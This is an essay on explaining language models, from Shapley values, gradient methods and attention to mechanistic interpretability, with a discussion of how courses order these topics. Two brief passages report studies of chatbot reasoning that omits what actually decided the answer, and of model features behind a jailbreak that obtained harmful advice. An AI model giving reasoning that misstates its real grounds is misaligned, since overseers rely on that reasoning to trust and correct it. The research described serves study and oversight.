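SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, an example that explains GPT-2's next word, replaces words with dots. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* uses the mask symbol. Molnar mentions an example that replaces place names with other place names, and notes that this keeps the sentence plausible but changes the interpretation. Suppose a sentiment model scores a sentence containing "loved" at 0.95, the same sentence without "loved" at 0.80, and the sentence with "hated" in its place at 0.20. "Loved" then contributes 0.15 compared with leaving the word out, or 0.75 compared with "hated".

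Most of these gaps also produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the change in output then reflects extrapolation rather than the word's actual role. The ten-room apartment with 30 square metres posed the same problem. It is worse for language models because Shapley values rely on coalitions that lack many words at once, and removing half the words from a prompt leaves mostly fragments.

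Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs solve this by changing the training. Unlike GPT-2, the company's language model Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens. A masked word is therefore an ordinary input for it, so it makes sense to ask what happens without that word.

### The price of a thousand tokens

Exact Shapley values for a prompt of 1,000 tokens would require $2^{1000}$ model calls, a number with 302 digits. Sampling makes an estimate possible but still takes a lot of compute. If the analyst uses ten random orders and runs through each forwards and backwards, as described earlier for the shap package, each order takes 2,000 calls and the whole estimate takes 20,000. That gives only 20 contributions per token, and the model has to process up to 20 million tokens to explain one answer.

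| Method | Features | Calls for a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,000 tokens | About $10^{301}$ |
| Sampled Shapley values, ten orders both ways | 1,000 tokens | 20,000 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 1,000 tokens | 1,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | 10 paragraphs | 1,024 |
| Exact Shapley values | 5 sections | 32 |
| Gradient methods without a path | 1,000 tokens | One forward and one backward pass |

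Molnar's figure of "at least a couple of hundred calls" suits a short question. But with 1,000 tokens, 200 calls would leave KernelSHAP's regression with far fewer equations than unknowns. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) shows how many calls a realistic study needs. It measured the effect of 100 adjectives on five models' answers to 285 questions, using 200 coalitions per question, or 57,000 calls per model. This was enough to identify the adjectives with large effects, but the estimates for those in the middle were noisy. Follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1.4 million calls.

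Molnar's method for explaining longer answers uses more model calls than necessary. He computes the values for "No", adds "No" to the input, computes the values for the next token, and so on. At 20,000 calls per token, a 200-token answer would take 4 million calls. The same 20,000 calls can cover the whole answer, because a transformer can score every token of a supplied answer in a single pass. However, the analyst needs access to those scores, and Molnar reports that some commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude, don't provide them. The fallback is to check whether the most likely token changes. If removing a word lowers the probability of "No" from 90% to 60%, this check shows no effect because "No" is still the most likely token.

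Approximations that need less computation have their own weaknesses. *llmSHAP* (2025) includes a version that computes Shapley values within a small window of features and holds everything outside it fixed. If a prompt states the same fact at the beginning and the end, each copy can then seem unimportant because the other is always present. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) analyses only a selection of the words, so a word outside the selection can't get credit. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids random sampling by calculating exact values for a nearest-neighbour model. That model is a surrogate, so calculating its values exactly doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the language model.

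### What the books offer

Two of the books discussed so far either have a chapter on language models or have a closely related book that does. Masís teaches three tools in his second edition: BertViz, which draws a transformer's attention weights; integrated gradients for tokens; and the Learning Interpretability Tool, an interactive program that includes LIME and counterfactuals. The integrated gradients example explains a predicted label, so readers learn to explain a transformer that classifies text rather than one that generates it. Readers without a graphics processor may also struggle to run the Learning Interpretability Tool. Masís recommends that they use Google Colab, an online coding service, but according to the book's code repository, the tool's widget doesn't work there.

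Molnar's *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (2023) comes closer to text generation. Its 14-page chapter on language models covers the right topics, with sections on defining the players in a text, removing them, experimenting with replacements, and models that turn text into text.

Packt's *Interpreting Hugging Face transformers with SHAP* gives a more confusing introduction. It says that the seven words of "I love playing chess with my friends" have 5,040 permutations and that SHAP is therefore challenging for long texts. The number is correct, but the permutations are orders in which to reveal the words, and they involve only 128 coalitions, or subsets of the words. The section also says the goal is to find how each word changes the sentence's meaning, but SHAP measures changes in the model's output.

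Bau Lab's *Week 7* is a better example of how to teach these problems as part of the method. It applies LIME, SHAP, gradients and attention-based methods to language models, and its learning objectives include saturation, how to choose a baseline, and how much computation the methods need.

### Do the scores match the model?

Gradient methods are attractive because they take little compute. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) is the main alternative to integrated gradients for transformers. It passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs to that step. Attention needs special rules because it multiplies quantities together. AttnLRP splits a product's share of the score equally between its two factors. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes the whole share back through the content that attention copies.

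*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting is arbitrary because the result depends on where the brackets go, even when the function is the same. For the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, calculating (2 · 3) · 4 gives the factors a relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while calculating 2 · (3 · 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6.

They then tested the methods on BERT, an older transformer that reads text but doesn't write it, using short film reviews (SST) and longer ones (IMDB). One test correlates each word's attribution with the effect of removing that word alone. The other removes words in order of relevance and scores how well the ranking separates important words from unimportant ones:

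| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal in order | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Removing each word alone | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

For BERT, scores from integrated gradients, the method in Masís's chapter, have essentially no relationship with how the prediction changes when a word is removed. A reader who takes a high score to mean "the prediction depends on this word" would therefore be mistaken. The mismatch doesn't mean the scores are miscalculated, since integrated gradients uses a different baseline.

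In the last row, ranking words by their individual effects does much worse than LRP on the longer reviews once many words are removed. A long review often repeats the same point, so removing any one word changes little, as with "superb" and "excellent" in the toy model. You and colleagues judge the other methods against the removal of single words, which is a poor standard for repetitive text.

Tan and colleagues tried AttnLRP on 926 mistakes by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks ranged from school mathematics to long agent sessions whose prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. To be usable, a mistake needed a clear first wrong token and an alternative that would have let the model recover. Only about one in five qualified, from 17% for the agent sessions to 41% for mathematics.

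In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, the researchers could find a reason for the model's error by looking at the scores for the prompt. The small model that broke the rule against commas gave the word "commas" too little weight, while in a larger model the word counted clearly against writing a comma. Many mathematical errors stayed unexplained. For instance, no word in the prompt explains a wrong digit in 1.0175 to the power of 20.

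Having two people check whether a heatmap makes sense tests its plausibility. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to move the model away from its error, so the scores are useful for repairing a prompt even if they are an incomplete explanation.

Other evaluations provide much weaker support. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) extends LIME to language models and reports that its attributions look better for models with higher published accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80 across only three models. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. The test is also a flawed measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should highlight irrelevant words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language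 Models* (2026) uses more appropriate tests, such as deletion and sufficiency, on six models but only seven prompts.

Analysts can also apply SHAP to a network's internal representations. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to turn GPT-2's activations into learned features and trained a probe to predict a film review's sentiment from them. They scored the features with several attribution methods, then altered each feature and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". For the nonlinear probe, the rankings from SHAP and the gradient methods agreed (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but they correlated at most 0.28 with the size of the actual effects and didn't reliably predict the direction of those effects.

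Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence of faithfulness, which supports the earlier objection to Molnar's advice to use several methods. But their experiment is a harsh test of SHAP. It compares attributions that explain the probe with effects in GPT-2, so SHAP might have described the probe perfectly and still failed.

### Attention weights and written reasoning

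At each position, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and mixes their contents accordingly. BertViz draws larger weights as thicker lines. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that it is unsafe to read such weights as showing what the model relied on, partly because very different weights can lead to the same output.

A head with two tokens shows the difficulty. Its output is $a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2$, where the $a$'s are weights and the $v$'s are contents:

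| Weights | Contents | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 and 5 | 0.5 |

Swapping the weights in the first row changes nothing. In the third row, the token with a weight of 0.1 supplies the entire output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a trained network computes its attention weights from the text, so they can't take arbitrary values. Finding other weights that give the same output for one sentence doesn't show that a network could have learned to produce them. The paper sets out tests for when attention weights are informative.

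Both sides have a point, and the dispute is now largely about what people want to learn from the weights. The weights accurately show where a head took information from, but not whether that information affected the answer. The results for attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through all the layers, fit this view. Its scores had a correlation of at most 0.08 with the effect of removing single words, yet it beat integrated gradients when words were removed in ranked order. Attention is a good source of guesses about a model, and removing the word in question tests them.

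Students usually first meet a different kind of explanation, the reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer. Madsen and colleagues say this reasoning need not reflect the actual computation, citing five studies from 2023 to 2025, including work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. One way to check is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the answer switches to C and the reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out what decided the answer. Madsen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the text and the computation separate channels, because the model reads its own reasoning as it writes, and later tokens can depend on it. Researchers can test for this dependence by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution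 Graphs* (2025) estimates it without editing, by averaging token scores into a score for each pair of sentences. The written reasoning may therefore contain some real causes of the answer and omit others, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

### Sorting the methods again

Molnar's distinction between interpretable by design and post-hoc explanation is the least useful for sorting methods here. Steerling-8B is supposed to be interpretable by design, yet its method for measuring a word's importance is to mask the word and run the model again, which is a standard post-hoc procedure. The difference is that Steerling-8B was trained in a way that makes the result meaningful. The model also calculates each output score as a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the whole network understandable, and a variable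 labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender. It is clearer to ask which particular question a model's training lets us answer.

Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If independent tests confirm this, Rudin's advice to prefer readable models could be partly applied to text.

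The difference between local and global explanations still matters, provided the analyst states whether "local" means one token, one answer or one conversation. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that SHAP values for a single sentence correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the effects (0.14 for one probe and 0.09 for the other, among active features), but values averaged over many sentences correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44). A global summary can therefore mislead even when the local scores contain some information.

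The choice between model-agnostic and model-specific methods now depends mainly on access. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model has to alter the input and observe the output, while someone with the weights can use gradients or relevance propagation with a tiny fraction of the compute, or replace activations inside the network. This is now the most useful distinction in practice, although the reason given for it in the books is that people often replace their models.

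### Finding the passage behind an answer

The textbook methods work best on language models when there are few features and removing one leaves a normal input. For example, many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the retrieved passages to the prompt. A user may want to know which passage an answer is based on, perhaps to trace an error.

This task avoids most of the difficulties above. Each passage is a natural feature, and a prompt without it is still ordinary, because the search might not have found it. With ten passages, removing one at a time takes 11 calls and exact Shapley values take 1,024. Shapley values are worth the extra calls if passages overlap. When either of two passages is enough to produce the answer, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero, while their Shapley values are 1/2 each.

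*TracLLM* (2025) tests methods for this task on long prompts. In three sets of tests, Shapley values had a precision (the share of selected texts that were correct) of 0.76 to 0.89. The paper's own method did as well as Shapley values with 20 random orders and needed less computation. Both did better than a LIME-style surrogate when given a large budget.

A user can check the result by deleting the top passage and asking again. If the answer changes, the model depended on that passage. Someone still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the original answer.

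## How far do the books prepare a student for mechanistic interpretability?

Deleting a passage and asking the model again shows whether it depended on the passage, but not how it used it. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the model uses such information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic: it must deal with the model's internals and support causal claims by changing those internals. SHAP values and saliency maps fail the first condition, while an ordinary probe meets the first but fails the second.

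### The residual stream, patching and circuits

A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token, and each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. After $L$ layers, the stream is

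$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{attn}_k + \text{mlp}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are what the two parts of each layer add. A later layer's contribution depends on what the earlier layers added, so removing an early term also changes the later ones. This makes the sum harder to interpret than a linear regression, even though it looks similar.

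*Activation patching* measures an effect that includes these later changes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* with two inputs for GPT-2 small. After "The keys on the cabinet" the model should prefer "are", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should prefer "is". The researcher runs the model on the first input but swaps in one component's activation from the second. If the preference for "are" drops sharply, that component carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

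A *circuit* is a small set of connected components that produces a behaviour. The best-known one continues repeated sequences, such as A B C A B. One attention head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a later head finds the position with that information and predicts C.

Hanna and colleagues check a circuit by replacing the activations on every connection outside it with those from the altered input and seeing whether the model still shows the behaviour. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the altered input. They look for circuits that score at least 0.85 with only 1–2% of the connections. Barez and colleagues give a lower figure, estimating that the typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

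### More features than dimensions

A single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more learned features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap a little.

Two units can hold three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Suppose the network reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero:

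| Features present | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one feature at a time and fails completely for three, so it suits features that rarely occur together. If a network uses this scheme, labelling its units one by one, as network dissection does, would miss the features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis, since units can respond to several concepts even when a network has enough units for all its features.

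Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate features. They turn an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuild $h$ from the list:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction of one learned feature. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most strengths to zero, but it also shrinks the others. For a single feature with a true strength of 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the learned strength is 2.5. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

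Other problems are harder to fix. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may never activate, according to Barez and colleagues. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, so that a feature for words starting with S stays off for the word "short". Retraining the autoencoder with another random seed often recovers fewer than half of the features. In a March 2025 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and made this research a lower priority. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, cites that update.

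### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows which learned features led to one output token and how those features affected each other. To build one, researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder and calculate how much each feature adds to later ones.

The result is a surrogate model, so the textbook advice about surrogates applies. Barez and colleagues report that one such surrogate predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer transformer on only about half of the prompts. For a single prompt, researchers can make the two match exactly by freezing the attention weights and adding a correction at every layer, but this match is not evidence that the graph is right. A surrogate that values an apartment at €280,000 would also match a prediction of €300,000 after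 a correction of €20,000, whatever rule it used. A better check is to change a feature and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. Freezing the attention weights also means that the graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens.

Researchers also have to work out what the features mean. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that all earlier work of this kind relied on ad hoc human interpretation. Their system groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group and scores the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that obtained harmful advice.

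### Saturation inside the network

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and activation patching needs a separate run for each. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation, $a'$ is its replacement, and $M$ is the output score. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is essentially gradient times input, measured from a baseline. It therefore has the same problem with saturation.

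Suppose an internal unit's effect on the output is $1 - \max(0, 1 - a)$, the function that described the cockatoo's crest, and a researcher patches its activation from 2 to 0:

| Method | Calculation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | Slope of 0 at $a = 2$, times −2 | 0 |
| Averaging the slopes along the path | Average slope of 0.5, times −2 | −1 |

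Attribution patching from 2 to 0 makes the unit look irrelevant. From 0 to 2, the slope at the start is 1, so the estimate is +2, twice the true change of +1. The unit's apparent importance therefore depends on which input supplies the gradient.

Gradient-based estimates also show large errors on real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and actual effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about double the actual effects on the line of best fit. The gradient method was still better overall at finding circuits than automated circuit discovery, which is slower.

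Hanna and colleagues repaired the method with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the slopes at five points between the two inputs. On six tasks, its circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, although circuits based on actual patching were sometimes better still. EAP-IG can also score a patch by how far it moves the model's whole set of output probabilities. Plain attribution patching can't use this score because the distance is at its minimum of zero before the patch, so the slope there is also zero and every connection would look irrelevant.

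Other researchers have borrowed from input attribution in similar ways. *EAP-GP* (2025) also addresses saturation and points out how much integrated gradients depends on the chosen path. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that did well with BERT on film reviews.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network, not to the unit that the researcher patches. The curvature of a unit's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered (0.04), so inspecting the unit alone won't reveal saturation. They add a term for the curvature of the whole network:

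$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the Hessian, this time of the output score. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. For models of that size, integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

A single correction wouldn't help in the worked example, because the slope and the curvature are both zero at $a = 2$. Five steps would give −0.8. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes a smooth function, and this one has a kink, so the example is a harsher test than most transformers would be. Their procedure would at least flag the unit, since it treats any estimate of exactly zero as unreliable.

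### Baselines, strange activations and random controls

The second prompt in a patching experiment works as a baseline. Hanna and colleagues study the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. In the altered version, the war starts in 1701. A component that only makes the model write a number should have a similar activation in both versions, so patching it changes little, just as a black pixel receives no attribution when the baseline is a black image. The resulting circuit may explain why the model gives later years a higher probability, but not why it writes a year at all.

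Changing a model's internal activations can also produce unrealistic cases, like the impossible apartments. Some researchers remove a component by setting its activation to zero. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that zero may lie outside the component's normal range, so the model can break even if the component was unimportant. Replacing the activation with one from another real input is safer, but the resulting combination of activations may still never occur naturally.

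The scrambling tests for saliency maps have also found a new use. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values:

| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features look | 0.90 | 0.87 |
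| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, which leaves open whether the trained features are real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives a slightly better picture. All six benchmarks it tested gave much lower scores to an autoencoder with a random encoder than to a trained one with the same average number of active features. But shuffling the output directions, so that each feature wrote the wrong thing into the model, hardly changed the scores on three of the benchmarks. Those three use only the half of the autoencoder that detects features, so a good score on them doesn't show whether the features work for steering.

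*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random control into a statistical test for any explanation, including circuits and concept activation vectors. (The title alludes to a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish.) The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and counts how many of the resulting explanations, $b$, fit at least as well as the real one:

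$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

With 19 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Testing thousands of components this way would also require the correction for multiple tests discussed earlier for TCAV.

Circuits can also be as unstable as LIME's explanations, so reporting one circuit from one set of prompts is about as informative as reporting one run of LIME. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the inputs or settings can produce very different circuits. Fast approximations cause only part of this instability, because even the exact effect of a component varies a lot from one input to another. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept can also change the circuit substantially.

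### What a student still has to learn

The books do less to prepare readers for the experiments. Masís's chapter on transformers usefully shows attention weights and token scores, but a student also needs to know how each attention head reads from the residual stream and writes back to it.

Li's chapter on concepts introduces directions and dot products. A student then needs to know when individual units matter. They matter in an MLP because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. No such operation acts on the residual stream, so one could, roughly speaking, rotate all its vectors, rotate the weights that read and write them to match, and get the same outputs. The rotation could move a feature spread over two units onto one. A student may therefore find a French direction in the residual stream, but it makes little sense to look for "the French neuron" there.

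The books prepare students least for testing a hypothesis about a mechanism. Suppose a student thinks that one attention head passes on only whether the subject is plural. Replacing its activation with the one from "The dogs near the car" should then leave the model's preference for "are" intact, even though that sentence is about something else. An activation from "The dog near the car" should move the preference towards "is". If the first swap changes the answer, the head carries other information too, and the hypothesis is wrong. Researchers call a systematic version of this test *causal scrubbing*. The books are right to teach students to turn an explanation into a prediction and test it, but students have to apply this habit to activations.

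The table rates Munn and Pitman's handbook and the five general texts compared earlier. A skill counts as taught if at least one of the six covers it well.

| Skill | In the books | What remains to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating effects from gradients | Taught | Applying the estimates to internal activations |
| Choosing a baseline | Taught | Writing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect |
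| Recognising unrealistic inputs | Taught | Recognising unrealistic activations |
| Checking a surrogate against its model | Taught | Checking that both respond alike to interventions |
| Running random controls | Partly taught | Building controls for circuits and sparse autoencoders |
| Linear algebra of activation spaces | Partly taught | Superposition and changes of basis |
| Transformer architecture | Partly taught | How heads and MLPs use the residual stream |
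| Separating activations into learned features | Absent | Training and testing sparse autoencoders |
| Intervening inside a network | Absent | Patching, removing and steering activations |
| Testing a hypothesis about a mechanism | Absent | Predicting the result of a swap before running it |

No single book covers everything marked as taught. Molnar covers unrealistic inputs best, and Munn and Pitman cover baselines best. Barez and colleagues have published code notebooks that reproduce key findings, which could supply much of the missing practice. Vocabulary is a smaller obstacle. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that "feature" means an input variable in ordinary machine learning but a property encoded inside the network in mechanistic work. A student who doesn't know this could misread a paper from the start.

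### Old lessons or a different question?

Researchers disagree about how separate the two fields are. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe how language processing researchers accused mechanistic researchers of "rediscovering" methods others had already refined. Probing, for instance, was in use well before anyone called it mechanistic. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to 1990s work on sparse coding.

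*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the methods also share a basic weakness. It classes sparse autoencoders, attributions and probes as post-hoc methods because they all rely on approximations instead of the model's own computation, though it says interventions on internal components partly reduce this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes the lack of guarantees from probes, sparse autoencoders, gradients and influence functions partly to ordinary training, which rewards good predictions but does nothing to make a model explainable.

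In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) defend the distinction by pointing to the different questions researchers in each field ask. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients were developed to explain why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) goes further, treating mechanistic interpretability as a field separate from post-hoc explanation.

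Sharkey and colleagues mention a good example, a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract any full turns, but the network used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. An input attribution could show only that both numbers mattered, which is true of either method, so even a perfect attribution couldn't be used to distinguish the two methods.

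Mechanistic interpretability still overlaps with older work on explanation. An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token after one prompt, which is a case of the older question of why a model made a particular decision. Many circuits are also found using gradient estimates that are closely related to saliency maps and have the same errors. The field's measurements are therefore the most open to the criticism that it repeats earlier work. It has the best case for addressing a new question when it recovers a method the network uses across many inputs.

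*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives evidence that this question needs its own experiments. Its 30 small recurrent networks all learned to determine with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried this information in each network. A set counted if swapping its activations between inputs changed the answer as expected more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A method that uses only the inputs and final answers would give all 30 networks the same explanation.

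## Should an AI safety course teach these methods first?

University teachers disagree about the order. Some spend weeks on LIME, SHAP and saliency maps before teaching circuits, while others start with the internals of a transformer and treat input attribution as a side topic.

### What current courses do

The University of Cambridge offers a 16-hour master's module on explainable AI. In the 2025–26 syllabus, students started with feature importance and training-data attribution, then studied interpretable models, concepts, methods that combine neural networks with logic, and attention. Mechanistic interpretability was the eighth of nine topics. A year earlier, it took up about two-thirds of the fifth lecture, where the lecturers promised students "exposure to interesting ideas" and warned them not to expect a systematic procedure.

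The 2026–27 syllabus for the University of Cambridge's *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* keeps attribution at the start but ends with mechanistic interpretability, language models and applications to AI safety. The objectives now include activation patching, ablation (removing a component) and steering. Students will need some familiarity with transformers for the second half. Molnar's third edition is the only textbook on the reading list. The only item marked "Highly Recommended" is the ARENA curriculum, hands-on exercises by Callum McDougall and others.

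Imperial College London's *Causality and Explanation in AI* follows a similar order, moving from attribution to the robustness of explanations and then to mechanistic interpretability. Other courses go from attribution to human concepts. A lecture in the University of Würzburg's *Concept-based Explainable AI* calls attribution "not entirely satisfying" when there are many features, then introduces TCAV and *concept bottleneck models*. These models predict named concepts, then calculate their answer from those concepts. In Turin, Ciravegna's *Concept-based Explainable AI* covered similar material in April 2026.

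David Bau has moved attribution later in his teaching. The January 2020 version of his course, at MIT CSAIL (2020), covered explaining predictions in its second session. His 2024 notes still placed saliency maps before the chapter on neurons. At Northeastern University (2026), his students begin with the *logit lens*, which turns the activations at each layer into a guess at the next token, and they steer a model in the second week. They reach integrated gradients in week 7, after patching and probes. The course's aim has also changed. According to Bau Lab's *Week 0*, teams of about three study how language models represent a concept from a field such as law or biology, and try to write a publishable paper. The new order may suit this new subject, so the change doesn't necessarily show that the old order failed.

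Other courses also start with a model's internals. Robert Minneker's University of Washington lecture *Interpretability* (February 2026) begins with circuits, then covers probes, sparse autoencoders and patching. Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025) gives Amsterdam students one week of lectures and paper presentations before they start group projects. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) starts with mostly mechanistic methods, then teaches human-centred ones.

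Stanford chose a compromise for a new spring 2026 course, which drew more than 200 applications. One of the ten sessions before the guest lectures covers behavioural analysis and input attribution, and most of the others cover probes, steering and causal methods.

### Arguments for starting with the textbooks

One argument is that students can check an explanation by hand when the model is small. That is true, but transformers can be small as well. Minneker removes the attention heads and MLPs from a transformer, so that its scores for the next token depend only on the current token:

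$$\text{logits} = W_U^{\top} W_E\, x$$

Here $x$ marks the current token, $W_E$ turns it into a vector, and $W_U$ turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Students get a small table of the product of the two matrices and read the predictions from it. After "the", the highest score is 2.4, for "cat", and after "sat" it is 3.1, for "on". Students can reject any claim that an earlier word influenced the prediction, because this model can't use earlier words. The argument therefore supports starting with simple models, but not necessarily with tabular ones.

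Another argument for teaching these methods is that researchers have thoroughly documented their failures, and several recur inside language models, including saturation, badly chosen baselines, unrealistic inputs and surrogates that fit for the wrong reason. This is the best argument, though it applies to some methods much more than others. Understanding integrated gradients helps a student learn circuit discovery, but knowing how TreeSHAP skips coalitions is of little use there.

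A teacher also has to make the connection explicit. The third lecture of the University of Cambridge's 2025 course gives three problems with feature attribution: pixels often mean little on their own, a heatmap doesn't tell anyone what to do, and attackers can manipulate it. The lecture presents concept methods as a way round these limits, but it also shows students that the replacements need checking too. It lists problems such as the cost of labelled examples, and the risk that ACE, which finds concepts by clustering patches of images, may treat concepts that matter for underrepresented groups as outliers and discard them.

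The third argument is about work outside research. Minneker lists SHAP and integrated gradients among the tools already used in production. He lists sparse autoencoder dashboards and steering as in limited use, and full circuit analysis as used only in research. When a deployed system fails, he recommends starting with attribution, then using probes, and patching only if necessary. He cites no survey for the list, but the workflow makes sense because the earlier steps take less time and compute.

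The law is a weaker reason to start with these methods. According to Minneker, the EU AI Act requires "sufficient transparency" in high-risk systems but not mechanistic interpretability, and behavioural tests with documentation currently satisfy most compliance requirements. If that is right, most companies don't need SHAP for compliance either. American lenders do have to give reasons for refusing a loan. That justifies a session on attribution for future auditors, but not half a course for people who will study language models.

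### Arguments against

A thorough introduction to the textbook methods takes a whole course. *Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the University of Edinburgh with ten lectures, four tutorials, two assignments and a final project. The course covers SHAP, counterfactuals, anchors, partial dependence, the deletion of training examples, and inTrees, which extracts short rules from a collection of decision trees. It discusses deep learning only briefly. Cambridge's new syllabus has the opposite problem, with nine topics in only ten hours of lectures.

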